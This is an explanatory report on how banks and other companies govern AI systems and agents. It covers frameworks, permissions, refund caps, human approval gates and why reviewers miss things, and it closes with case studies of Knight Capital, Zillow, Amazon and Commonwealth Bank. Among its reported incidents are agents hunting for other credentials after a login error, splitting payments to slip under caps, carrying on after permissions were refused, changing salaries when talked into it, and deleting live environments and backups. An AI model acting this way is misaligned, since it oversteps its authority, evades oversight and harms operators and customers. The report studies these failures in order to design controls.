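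The OCC's framework gives its examiners a common set of topics for questioning banks about AI. Mayer Brown describes it as the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator. It creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Law firms nevertheless advise banks to prepare evidence on the same topics. The firms sell this kind of advice, but they are very likely right here, because a bank that knows what its examiner may ask has little reason not to prepare.

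### When the vendor changes the model

Validation is hardest to rely on when a bank buys its model, because the vendor may replace the version that the bank tested. Steptoe notes that a single validation may not be enough for a system whose behaviour changes with model updates, new instructions or alterations by third parties. The vendor may also keep its code and training data secret. The Federal Reserve's guidance acknowledges this difficulty for the models it covers, but still recommends that banks validate the models they buy and keep comparing the outputs with real results.

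Validation still shows how the tested version performed and gives the bank a baseline for the next one. Testers can also examine the parts that the bank controls, such as the agent's instructions, the records it may read and the $50 ceiling on refunds. If the bank enforces that ceiling in its own payment software, a new model cannot raise it.

The bank can also ask the agent the same 300 questions every night. If an overnight update raised the error rate to 5 percent, the agent would get about 15 answers wrong, and somebody would notice the next morning. But if the update introduced a serious error that occurs in one conversation out of 10,000, the test would have only about a 3 percent chance of revealing it, while about four customers a month would encounter it. Repeating the test would add little, because the same questions would mostly miss the same errors.

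A bank can make model changes less of a surprise by asking for a contract that includes notice of material changes, a right to audit and a way to leave. It may also be able to stay on a fixed version of the model for a time. These terms work less well if the vendor has built its product on another company's model, because the vendor can't give notice of changes it hasn't been told about. The National Law Review describes how a bank might unknowingly depend on such a *fourth party*, with which it has no contract.

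*The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking*, by the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, suggests that banks and supervisors could make up for less certainty before an AI system's launch with more vigilance afterwards. It mentions continuous monitoring, ongoing audit and automatic circuit breakers that stop a system when something goes wrong. The association's members would benefit from faster launches, but the argument is reasonable for mistakes that a bank can undo, such as a wrongly charged fee that it can refund the next day. The argument is much weaker for a large payment to a fraudster or a refused mortgage that makes a family lose the house they wanted, because monitoring finds these mistakes only after the harm is done.

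### NIST, ISO and Singapore

Companies outside banking have no equivalent of an OCC examiner, and many take their procedures from general frameworks. The three best known are voluntary, but companies have to do different things to follow each one.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework lists outcomes a company should aim for, such as understanding how people will use a system and measuring its risks. The company chooses which outcomes matter and how to reach them. NIST issues no certificate, so a company can claim to follow the framework without anyone checking.

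Companies can seek outside certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year. To be certified, a company must assess its AI risks and its systems' effects on people, justify omitting any control the standard lists, run internal audits and have senior management review the results. The certifier checks how the company manages AI rather than whether each system behaves well, so a certified bank could still have a fee agent that gives wrong answers.

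Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, is much more specific about agents but offers no certificate. It recommends that a company restrict an agent's tools and data before deploying the agent, decide which actions need human approval, test how the agent uses its tools, and roll it out gradually.

Under NIST's framework, the bank should reconsider the risk when its agent gains the power to pay refunds, but it can do so in whatever way suits it. To keep an ISO certificate, it has to repeat its risk assessment for a significant change and keep a record for the certifier. Under Singapore's framework, it would ask how large a refund the agent may pay, who approves larger ones and whether anybody has tested the refund tool. A company that wants to control an agent will therefore probably learn most from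 Singapore's framework, while a customer who wants some proof from a supplier gets more from an ISO certificate.

Financial companies can use a still more detailed framework, the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which the US Treasury issued in February 2026, according to *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026). More than 100 financial institutions helped develop it, and it contains 230 control objectives. Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) stresses that many of these correspond to particular system behaviours, named owners and evidence for auditors. This makes it harder for a company to rely on general principles alone, but collecting the evidence could also leave staff no time to test the AI systems themselves.

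### Where the checks break

The most basic failure is that the company doesn't know it has the system. An inventory lists only what people chose to report, and an employee can connect an AI tool to a work mailbox in a few minutes without reporting it. Suppliers can cause the same problem: the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* warns that existing vendors may add AI functions or change their models without changing the contract. Software that the company registered years ago as a scheduling program may now contain an agent that writes to customers.

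Risk staff can look for AI systems missing from the inventory by comparing it with supplier invoices, network traffic and the list of accounts that can reach sensitive data. If they find 20 AI tools this way and only 12 are in the inventory, the eight missing tools are better evidence of how well the company controls AI than the 12 entries are.

Figures on how often these checks fail come mostly from surveys. In the autumn of 2026, IBM published a survey of more than 3,200 senior executives in eight countries in Europe and the Middle East. *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 54 percent acknowledged gaps or limitations in how their governance covered the AI of vendors and partners. Only 21 percent continuously monitored the risks of third-party AI, and 13 percent applied independent assurance or certification requirements to it. IBM sells software for governing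 AI, so it benefits if executives worry about such gaps, and a different survey might find fewer. But executives have little reason to exaggerate their own companies' weaknesses, so these admissions are more believable than the survey's more flattering results.

Of the executives surveyed, 98 percent said their companies had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. Responsibility below the board was much less clear. When asked who was responsible if an AI agent caused harm, executives most often named the chief information or technology officer, but only 17 percent gave that answer.

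Even where responsibilities are clear, risk staff may lack the power to stop a launch. When their governance fell behind their use of AI, 56 percent of the executives in IBM's survey said they pressed ahead within agreed risk limits, and about a third delayed deployment until the governance was ready. Pressing ahead can be acceptable. For example, the Federal Reserve's guidance allows a bank with an urgent need to use a model before validation is complete, provided it considers limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. But who sets the limits matters, because risk staff are only advisers if the head of customer service can set them herself.

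The revised bank guidance may have slightly weakened the position of internal validators. According to *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, a paper by the consultancy Management Solutions, the guidance takes a more flexible approach to organisational independence. The Federal Reserve reasons that the quality of a validation depends on its rigour rather than on where the validators sit in the company. This is true when validators are free to speak, but less so when their manager also has a launch date to meet, because they may then be less rigorous about that manager's model.

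A company can protect its risk staff with fairly little effort by letting them appeal to a chief risk officer who has direct access to the board, and by requiring any executive who overrules them to sign a written explanation. It can also track how often they refuse a system or attach conditions. A department that has approved 60 systems in a row without conditions has probably stopped trying to find problems, although the business units may have done excellent work.

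Internal auditors can fail less noticeably, by checking documents without testing the system. The Federal Reserve's guidance says that internal audit should generally not duplicate validation. This is sensible, because a second full validation would be expensive and probably find little. But an auditor who only confirms that the fee agent has an inventory entry, a validation report and a signed approval will report no problems even if an engineer removed the $50 ceiling last month.

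Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of a model's behaviour from audits of the access controls, logs and monitoring around it, and from audits of who makes decisions. Although they wrote about companies that develop AI models, the distinction is even more useful for companies that buy them. A buyer's auditors would struggle to examine a vendor's model, but they can examine the controls around it with ordinary IT audit skills. Findings about these controls also stay valid for longer, because the controls change more slowly than models do.

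An auditor could test the bank's fee agent in a few days. She could request a $51 refund from a test account, time how long the agent takes to stop after an engineer suspends it, and check whether anyone reconsidered the risk rating for each of ten recent changes. If the $51 refund goes through, she has found a problem that the bank's documents would not have shown.

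## How companies limit what an AI agent may do

Companies build limits into the accounts, payment systems and tools that an AI agent uses, because a refund over the agent's limit, such as an auditor's $51 test refund, fails only if software blocks it. An agent with a high risk rating should have more of these limits. Each limit prevents only some failures.

Take a large retailer whose AI agent pays 20,000 refunds a day, around the clock, at up to $500 each. The average refund is $40, and about 400 a day are above $200.

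### Identity and permissions

The retailer gives the agent its own account, which lets it look up orders and pay refunds but not change prices or edit the log of its actions. The separate account lets engineers tell the agent's actions from an employee's and disable its access without locking employees out.

*ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch* (Cross, 2026) describes a 2025 security test at ServiceNow, which sells software for running office processes, based on an interview with its chief technology officer, Pat Casey. Staff persuaded an AI agent that handled routine HR requests to change employees' salaries. The agent had access to a function that could write to the pay records, and although it was not supposed to use that function, nothing prevented it. A written instruction never to change salaries would still have depended on the agent following it, but without the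 function the agent could not have changed them, whatever staff said. ServiceNow has a commercial interest in this story because it sells a product for controlling agents, but any company can remove a permission without buying anything.

Companies often seem to give AI agents too much access. Bolling (2026) reports in *When the machine should stop and call a human* that OWASP, an industry body that tracks software security risks, recently moved "excessive agency" from sixth to third on its list of risks in AI applications.

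Agents also look for ways around an obstacle. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI developer Anthropic, describes an incident in which the company's coding agent, Claude Code, hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Limiting the permissions on an agent's own account does little good if the agent can read a password for an account with broader permissions.

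However well a company sets permissions, an agent allowed to issue refunds can still issue a wrong one. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed inside the permitted workspace but did more than they were asked to do.

### Caps on single refunds and on totals

The $500 ceiling on each refund prevents a misplaced decimal point from turning a $90 refund into $9,000, but it doesn't limit how many refunds the agent pays. Suppose a faulty update makes the agent pay the maximum on every request for six hours. At its usual rate, it would pay 5,000 refunds, for a total of $2.5 million.

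Now suppose a person must approve any refund above $200. If reviewers reject every wrong one, the company can lose at most $200 on each of the 5,000 refunds, or $1 million in total.

An hourly cap on total refunds limits the loss much further. If the retailer sets the cap at $100,000, an agent paying $500 each time reaches it after 200 refunds, in less than 15 minutes.

| Limit | Largest loss in a sudden six-hour failure | Review time per day |
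|---|---|---|
| $500 ceiling only | $2.5 million | None |
| Human approval above $200 | $1 million, if reviewers refuse every wrong refund | 20 hours |
| Stop at $100,000 an hour | $100,000 | None |
| Human approval of every refund | Depends on the reviewers | 1,000 hours |

The hourly stop on the total also limits losses if the agent speeds up. At ten times the usual rate, the loss would be $25 million with only the ceiling and $10 million if amounts above $200 also needed approval, but it would still be $100,000 with the hourly stop.

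However, the agent must stay stopped until a person restarts it. If the count resets every hour instead, the agent can lose $600,000 in six hours. A slower failure might never reach the cap. If the average refund rose from $40 to $110, the agent would pay about $92,000 an hour and overpay customers by $350,000 in six hours. An extra $5 on every refund would cost $100,000 a day, and the retailer would probably find the error only by checking a sample of refunds.

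An agent might also get around a cap on single payments by splitting a $450 payment into three of $150. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several permission requests, but the agent carried on by another route. The retailer therefore also needs a cap on the total paid per order or per customer.

### Approval gates

An approval gate can stop a refund that is within every cap but still wrong, such as $450 for a coat that the customer never bought. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. Software always blocks some actions, always allows others and sends the rest to a person. The retailer might block any refund to a card that the customer did not pay with, allow other refunds up to $200 and send larger ones to a person.

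As with risk ratings, the consequences of a mistake matter more than the difficulty of the task. In TechTarget's *ServiceNow AI push exposes different priorities in HR and IT* (2026), HR adviser Lisa Highfield says an IT agent's error leads to a follow-up ticket, while an HR agent's error on a critical issue may break a rule or damage the company's relationship with an employee.

Reviewers can also approve a larger piece of work instead of each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that ask a person to approve a whole plan or a finished change to a file. Other products ask only before the agent leaves a *sandbox*, a closed-off area where its mistakes can't affect anything else. These methods suit long tasks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes approving every action in such tasks as impossible.

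If each review takes three minutes, reviewing the 400 refunds above $200 takes 20 hours a day, or two to three full-time reviewers. Reviewing all 20,000 would take 1,000 hours a day, or 125 people working eight-hour days, and the retailer would save little by using an agent.

A failure would also overload the reviewers. In six hours they normally expect about 100 cases and have five working hours to review them, or three minutes per case. If the agent proposes a $500 refund for every customer, they get 5,000 cases and have 3.6 seconds for each. If they still take three minutes per case and let the queue grow, the money is safe, but honest customers will have to wait. If they hurry to clear the queue, the gate fails at the same time as the agent. To keep the loss on those 5,000 refunds below $1 million, they would have to refuse at least 60 percent of them.

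### How well people review

A recent experiment suggests that 60 percent may be optimistic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on 1,053 paid testers who used the coding agent in a test environment and approved or refused its commands. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

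An automated check, in which another AI model reviews each action, blocked 937 (89 percent) of the same 1,053 commands. People caught only six of the commands it missed, so adding human review would hardly have improved the result.

If refund reviewers caught only 13.6 percent, the retailer would lose about $2.2 million of the $2.5 million. They would probably catch more, because the testers were not working on their own projects and a refund is easier to understand than a line of code. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing prompts with the automated check.

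Earlier research on *automation bias*, the tendency to trust automated output over contrary evidence, gives another reason to expect better results from professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and no bias in four others. All four studies without the bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Three of the nine also did so, and they found much weaker bias than the other six. But Anthropic's testers did worse after 50 prompts, which low stakes alone don't explain, and a refund reviewer may see that many in a morning.

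People start approving requests out of habit when nearly all of them are harmless. Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of requests to take a single action but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes. This gap is consistent with people reading a few important requests more carefully than many trivial ones, though they may also find more to dislike in a plan.

The effort needed to reject an AI's suggestion also affects how well people review it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one if doing so took extra work. A retailer that lets reviewers approve with one click but makes them write a paragraph to refuse will therefore get too many approvals.

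In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made an identification before seeing AI advice that contradicted it. Members of the general public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0 percent of cases, and cadets at the US military academy at West Point did so in 3.9 percent. These rates may be low partly because participants had already committed themselves to an answer. The retailer could try hiding the agent's recommendation until the reviewer has made her own decision, though this would take some extra time.

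Reviewers also need to see what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompts gave users too little information (some reports had both problems). *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that an approval request show the surrounding software's warning before the agent's explanation, because an agent can describe a dangerous command in reassuring terms.

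A company can test whether its gate works. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests measuring how long reviewers take and how often they change or reject a proposal. It also suggests planting wrong proposals, which the system blocks even if a reviewer approves them. If the retailer plants ten wrong refunds a week and reviewers catch two, the agent can in practice pay refunds of up to $500 by itself. Without such a test, the weakness can go unnoticed for a long time, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns.

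### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Long before AI agents existed, stockbrokers had to deal with software that acted faster than people could review it. In November 2010 the SEC adopted the *market access rule* for brokers with direct access to the exchanges. The rule required controls to block orders that exceeded preset credit or capital limits or appeared to be errors, such as duplicates. Brokers also had to review these controls regularly, and their chief executives had to certify them every year.

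Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because its controls did not meet that standard. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight was installing new code on the eight servers of its order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the exchanges. A technician missed one server, which still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched this function on. In 2005 Knight had also moved the code that counted completed trades, without retesting the old function. When the market opened, the signal switched the old function on, and the eighth server kept sending orders for customer orders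 that had already been filled. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades.

The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to a system that could stop orders. Staff had to notice the breach on a monitoring screen that didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also didn't compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The company knew how to build an automatic stop, because one of its trading groups had one for certain strategies.

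Knight's compliance department had assessed the firm's controls with business and technology staff in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first case under the rule.

### Staged release, logs and rollback

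In a *staged release*, a new version of a system handles only a small share of the work at first. If the retailer gives a new version of its agent 1 percent of refunds, a six-hour failure costs at most $25,000. As with the bank's nightly test questions, rare errors can still get through, because the new version handles only 1,400 refunds in a week. Knight released its code in stages over several days but didn't notice the missed server. The SEC thought a simple double-check by a second person could have caught it.

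Logs show which refunds were wrong and when the trouble began, but they don't stop anything by themselves. ServiceNow also uses them to monitor whether agents' results drift from what the company intended, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Logs often fail because nobody reads them. On the morning of the loss, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails about the error in the last hour and a half or so before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them. The retailer could instead set an alarm that goes off when the average refund doubles within an hour.

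*Rollback* means restoring an earlier version of the software or data. Knight tried it while the market was open by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This activated the old function on those servers too, which made the problem worse.

Backups don't help if the agent can delete them. Fortune (2026), reporting on a ServiceNow event, describes an agent that encountered a credential error and deleted a company's production database and all its backups of customer data in nine seconds. Refunds are difficult to reverse even with backups, because the retailer would have to ask thousands of customers for the money back. It could hold larger refunds for a day, which would give it time to cancel mistaken ones but annoy customers who are owed the money.

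### A shut-off and someone to use it

Knight's technology staff searched for the cause while the router kept trading. The SEC found that they had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. An engineer who must first find the cause, or get a vice-president's permission, may use up most of the time when stopping the system would help. The retailer should therefore give one person on each shift the authority to stop the agent on suspicion alone.

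That person also has to know which agent to stop. In ITPro's *AI let ServiceNow reduce headcount*, ServiceNow's chief executive, Bill McDermott, predicts that the average Fortune 500 company will have 2.5 agents per employee within two years. His company sells software for managing agents, so the forecast may be too high. But it would mean 125,000 agents at a company with 50,000 employees. A shut-off would be of little use there without an accurate inventory of the agents and the other systems that depend on each one.

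Stopping an agent may leave its requests for approval open. If 40 refunds are waiting for approval when the agent stops, a reviewer who clicks "approve" ten minutes later could still release the money. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends withdrawing every open request when the agent is stopped, so that the software refuses any later answer.

People hesitate to shut off an agent when doing so would cause another crisis. Without the agent, the retailer would need about 1,000 hours of staff time a day to handle refunds at the same pace. The retailer could prepare a simple program that pays undisputed refunds under $20 by fixed rules while the others wait. The person on duty would then have less reason to delay shutting off the agent.

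### What the limits cost

Approval steps slow companies down. Anthropic reports that, among business customers that adopted Claude Code's automated check, users who relied on it instead of approving each action shipped about 25 percent more code changes. Some of those users may already have been more productive. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four sessions at once because he doesn't have to keep clicking "approve". He still reviews the agent's actions himself when they affect other teams.

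Requiring too many approvals can also make a system less safe, because people turn the checks off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. In sessions flagged by its safety systems, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. The two sets of sessions may have involved different work, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

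*Top ServiceNow exec on clients delivering ‘life-changing’ results with AI agents* (Burleigh, 2026) reports ServiceNow executive Paul Fipps's view that some clients "can't rely on humans" to keep agents in check. The evidence supports him on repetitive approvals, but automated checks also make mistakes. In an earlier test, Anthropic's automated check missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached and wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

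If reviewers cost $30 an hour, checking the refund agent's 400 larger refunds costs $600 a day. The hourly stop already limits a sudden failure to $100,000, so the gate is useful mainly for catching individual mistakes. It breaks even if reviewers stop two wrong $300 refunds a day. If they find fewer, the retailer would do better to check a sample and spend the saved hours investigating unusual patterns. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports a similar shift among experienced users, who approve fewer single steps but interrupt the agent more often.

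Requiring human approval makes the most sense for actions that are rare and hard to undo. If a retailer's AI agent proposed closing ten customers' accounts a day, one person could spend 15 minutes reviewing each proposal and finish in two and a half hours.

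## How companies have pulled back AI systems after failures

Companies rarely say publicly how they took authority away from an AI system. The best-documented cases are those that a newspaper, a union or a lawsuit made public. Four episodes, at Zillow, Amazon (twice) and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, partly show who noticed the problem, who stepped in and what changed. They differ greatly in size. Zillow closed a business and cut a quarter of its workforce, while Amazon's first episode interrupted a single tool in one region.

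### Zillow's house purchases

Zillow is an American property website known for the *Zestimate*, an automated estimate of a home's value. In 2018 it began buying homes to repair and resell, through a service called Zillow Offers. Shareholders later sued, and *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc.* (2022), the federal court's first major ruling in the case, summarises their account of how the pricing worked. When a homeowner asked for an offer, a pricing expert adjusted the Zestimate, and other models estimated how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. In February 2021 Zillow removed the expert from the initial offer in some markets.

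Zillow's home-buying business depended on predicting prices three to six months ahead. Zillow Group (2021) told investors on a call that it had aimed to keep its average profit or loss per home within 2 percentage points of breaking even. Instead, it made 5.76 percent in the second quarter of 2021 and expected to lose 5 to 7 percent in the fourth.

Zillow's second-quarter profit was already a warning sign, because earning almost three times the intended maximum meant the model's price estimates were about as wrong as if it had lost the same amount. But people seldom investigate good results, and Zillow wanted to buy more homes. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, had set a goal of buying 5,000 a month by 2024, or about $1.9 billion of homes a month at Zillow's average sale price in 2021.

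Zillow Group's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2021, gives the Zestimate's median error as 7.26 percent for homes that were not on the market. Random errors should mostly cancel out over thousands of purchases, but less so when sellers can choose, because an owner who knows her home's value is more likely to accept an offer that is too high. Only about a tenth of serious sellers accepted Zillow's offers, so this selection effect could have been large, although nobody has published how much it cost.

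On 17 October 2021 Bloomberg reported that Zillow had stopped making new offers on homes for the rest of the year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zillow’s flipping halt marks major collapse in housing push* (2021). Zillow confirmed this the next day and blamed a backlog of renovations. Two weeks later the investment bank KeyBanc reported that Zillow was listing many homes for less than it had paid. On 2 November the board decided to close Zillow Offers.

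Barton told investors that Zillow could have blamed extraordinary events, adjusted its models and carried on, but he thought it would be naive to expect no further surprises. He also said the errors had made Zillow look like a "leveraged housing trader", a business that could at some point put the whole company at risk. The board therefore treated the forecasting error as a problem that better engineering might not fix.

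Closing the business did not stop the losses straight away, because a company that switches off a pricing model still has to honour the contracts it signed at the model's prices. Zillow Group (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million for the third quarter and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth, mostly on homes it had agreed to buy but did not yet own. Nearly half of the expected loss was still to come. The last of these purchases went through in January 2022.

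The full-year write-down was $407.9 million, less than Zillow had feared, and the closure cost another $71.2 million in impairment and restructuring charges. By early February 2022, the company had sold, or agreed terms for, more than 85 percent of the homes it expected to resell. Zillow had also stopped buying homes in early 2020 because of the pandemic, but resumed everywhere by August. This time it dismantled the business, so it could not simply start buying again.

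### The managers who may have overruled the model

Zillow's shareholders explain the losses differently. They allege that the models set offers too low to meet the buying targets, and that managers responded in mid-2021 with "Project Ketchup", which added a fixed percentage, or *overlay*, to the prices that the algorithm and the pricing analysts had produced. The 2022 ruling puts the average increase at 4 to 8 percent across all markets. A later ruling in the same case, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc.* (2024), describes increases of up to 7 percent and says purchases more than doubled in one quarter.

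The alleged overlays are large enough to make this explanation plausible. According to the shareholders, Zillow overpaid for nearly 18,000 homes and expected to write off as much as $569 million, or about $32,000 per home. Seven percent of Zillow's average sale price that year was about $27,000. If managers added the full 7 percent to nearly every offer, which nobody has established, the overlays could account for most of the expected loss.

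The overlays may have looked sensible at the time. Zillow had just made 5.76 percent per home. If the market had kept rising at the same pace, raising offers by about that much would have brought the company close to breaking even. On this reading, the managers corrected the model for the previous quarter's error just as the market changed.

Zillow denies any wrongdoing, and the court has not decided whether the allegations are true. In 2022 it had to accept them as true when deciding whether the case could proceed. On 5 October 2026, the US Supreme Court refused to hear Zillow's challenge to the certification of the shareholders as a class, and Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* gives September 2027 as the trial date. The shareholders allege that Zillow attributed purchases to better pricing models and strong demand when the overlays had produced them. Presto, the drive-through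 company, had similarly hidden the people behind its AI.

Six derivative suits accuse Zillow's directors and officers of failing to maintain effective internal controls. *Commitments and Contingencies*, edgar.tools' copy of a note in Zillow's annual report for 2025, records that the courts had put all six on hold. The suits are unusual among derivative suits over AI because they concern a system in use, while those against Adobe and Alphabet concern training data. They may still reveal little about the duty of oversight in Delaware, since Zillow is a Washington company and Washington's courts have not decided whether to recognise that duty.

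### The environment that Amazon's agent deleted

In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, stopped working. Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about why. According to the technology news site GeekWire's summary of the newspaper's account, which relied on four people familiar with the matter, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the whole set-up the software ran in, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve problems without human intervention, and called the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

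Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "not AI". It said that an engineer's *role*, the set of permissions under which a person or program works, had been misconfigured and was too broad, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. According to Amazon, the outage affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and the company received no customer enquiries about it. GeekWire adds that the region was in mainland China.

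The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests, and differ mainly over what to call the cause. In its statement, Amazon did not dispute that Kiro had deleted the environment, and the newspaper had already printed Amazon's argument about user error. Amazon has a commercial reason to blame the permissions because it sells AI coding agents to AWS customers, while the newspaper's sources are anonymous and outsiders cannot question them.

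Several employees told the Financial Times that the disruption was the second in recent months to involve AI tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Amazon's denial is therefore about where the second event happened and does not settle what role AI played.

Amazon responded with several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access (access to the live systems that customers use). It is unclear whether a colleague now reviews every change or only the decision to grant access. Reviewing each change would have given someone a chance to refuse the deletion, while reviewing only the grant of access would have helped if the reviewer noticed that the role was too broad. Amazon has not published evidence of how well the new rule works, and outsiders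 have no way to check.

### The outages in Amazon's shop

In early March 2026, customers could not check out or see prices on Amazon's retail website and app, and more than 22,000 people reported trouble to the tracking site Downdetector (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). Amazon attributed the outage to "a software code deployment".

The Financial Times then obtained internal documents about a meeting to discuss this and other recent outages. According to the newspaper, the documents described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning failures that spread widely, and listed changes made with the help of generative AI among the contributing factors. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, reportedly wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior colleague to approve their AI-assisted changes.

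Amazon denied that it had introduced any such requirement. It described the meeting as a routine weekly review and said that only one of the incidents had involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said that none of the outages involved AI-written code and that the cause of the incident with the tool was "unrelated to AI". It updated its internal guidance. It also said that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

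Treadwell may have announced a plan that Amazon then dropped or narrowed, which would reconcile the reported email with the company's denial, but this is a guess. If the rule did exist, its design was questionable because it depended on how an engineer had produced a change, not on what the change could break. Engineers could also have avoided the delay by not disclosing that they had used AI.

Amazon's phrase "unrelated to AI" goes too far. An AI tool gave wrong advice, an engineer acted on it, and an outage followed, so the tool was at least part of the chain of events. Amazon is more convincing when it says that its systems let one team's mistake spread further than it should have. The AI tool could not change anything itself, and a person who read the same outdated wiki without the tool might have made the same mistake, though she might have noticed the date on the page.

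### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's biggest bank, told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that 45 of them were customer service jobs the bank meant to replace with a new AI voice bot. The bot sorted incoming calls (Crozier, 2025, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*). The bank told Cyber Daily that automating simple queries would free its staff for more complex ones.

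CBA expected the bot to reduce calls by 2,000 a week, but calls increased, according to The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’* (2025). In *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, the Finance Sector Union says managers offered overtime and put team leaders on the phones while the bank was still claiming that call volumes had fallen. The union says in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* that the bank refused to be open about the numbers, so the union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

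In August, Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) reversed its AI-driven job cuts. It confirmed to Information Age that its decision to make the cuts had been wrong and that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". Matt Comyn, the chief executive, said the bank had apologised to the staff and offered them a choice between staying and voluntary redundancy, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025).

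Even the bank's own forecast would have been weak support for the cuts. Forty-five people working 38 hours each work 1,710 hours a week. If the bot saved 2,000 calls a week, each call would have had to take about 51 minutes of staff time to replace all 45 jobs. At a more typical ten minutes per call, the bot would have saved about 333 hours, or nine jobs. The bank may have counted other savings, and these employees may have had duties besides answering calls, but a risk department could have asked to see this simple arithmetic before anyone lost a job.

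The bank reversed a staffing decision that managers had based on what they expected from the software. Nobody has reported that the bot exceeded its authorised scope or that the bank withdrew it. The reversal also kept staff who could take over if the bank switched the bot off. A company that dismisses those staff before an AI system has proved itself will find it much harder to switch the system off, because nobody is left to do the work. The bank could have run the bot for three months, counted the calls that still reached staff, and only then decided how many people it needed.

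### Too much autonomy or too much access

Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about whether the December failure came from a role with too many permissions or from letting an AI agent choose what to do. The difference matters to any company with AI agents. If the role was the problem, the company needs the access controls it should have had before AI, but if the agent's freedom to choose was the problem, better permissions may only postpone the next failure.

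If Kiro had worked under a narrower role that did not permit deletion, it might still have tried to delete the environment, but it would have failed and there would have been no outage of this kind. An engineer with Kiro's broad role, working by hand, could also have deleted the environment, as Amazon points out. But an engineer asked to fix a problem in a live system would very rarely start by destroying it, and one who considered it would probably ask a colleague first.

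So the broad role made the damage possible, and the agent's freedom to choose its actions probably made it much more likely. Amazon is right that any tool could have caused the same outage, but tools may differ in how often they would. An engineer can have excessive access for years without noticing it, but an agent may try whatever seems likely to finish the task. After a login error, for example, Anthropic's coding agent searched configuration files for other credentials.

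Suppose one role in 200 is too broad. A company with 1,000 engineers then has about five people with access they should not have, and most of them will never use it. If the company creates 1,000 AI agents and sets their roles no more carefully, about five agents will also have too much access, and they can run all day and act without pausing. Access control is still the better place to begin, since a company can test permissions much better than it can test an agent's judgement. But Amazon's explanation is a reason to be more careful with agents, because it shows that even one of the most experienced cloud operators sometimes gets a role wrong.

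If the role was misconfigured, as Amazon says, then the company had not meant to allow what the role permitted. That means Kiro acted outside its authorised scope and Amazon's controls failed to stop it, whether or not anyone calls it an AI failure.

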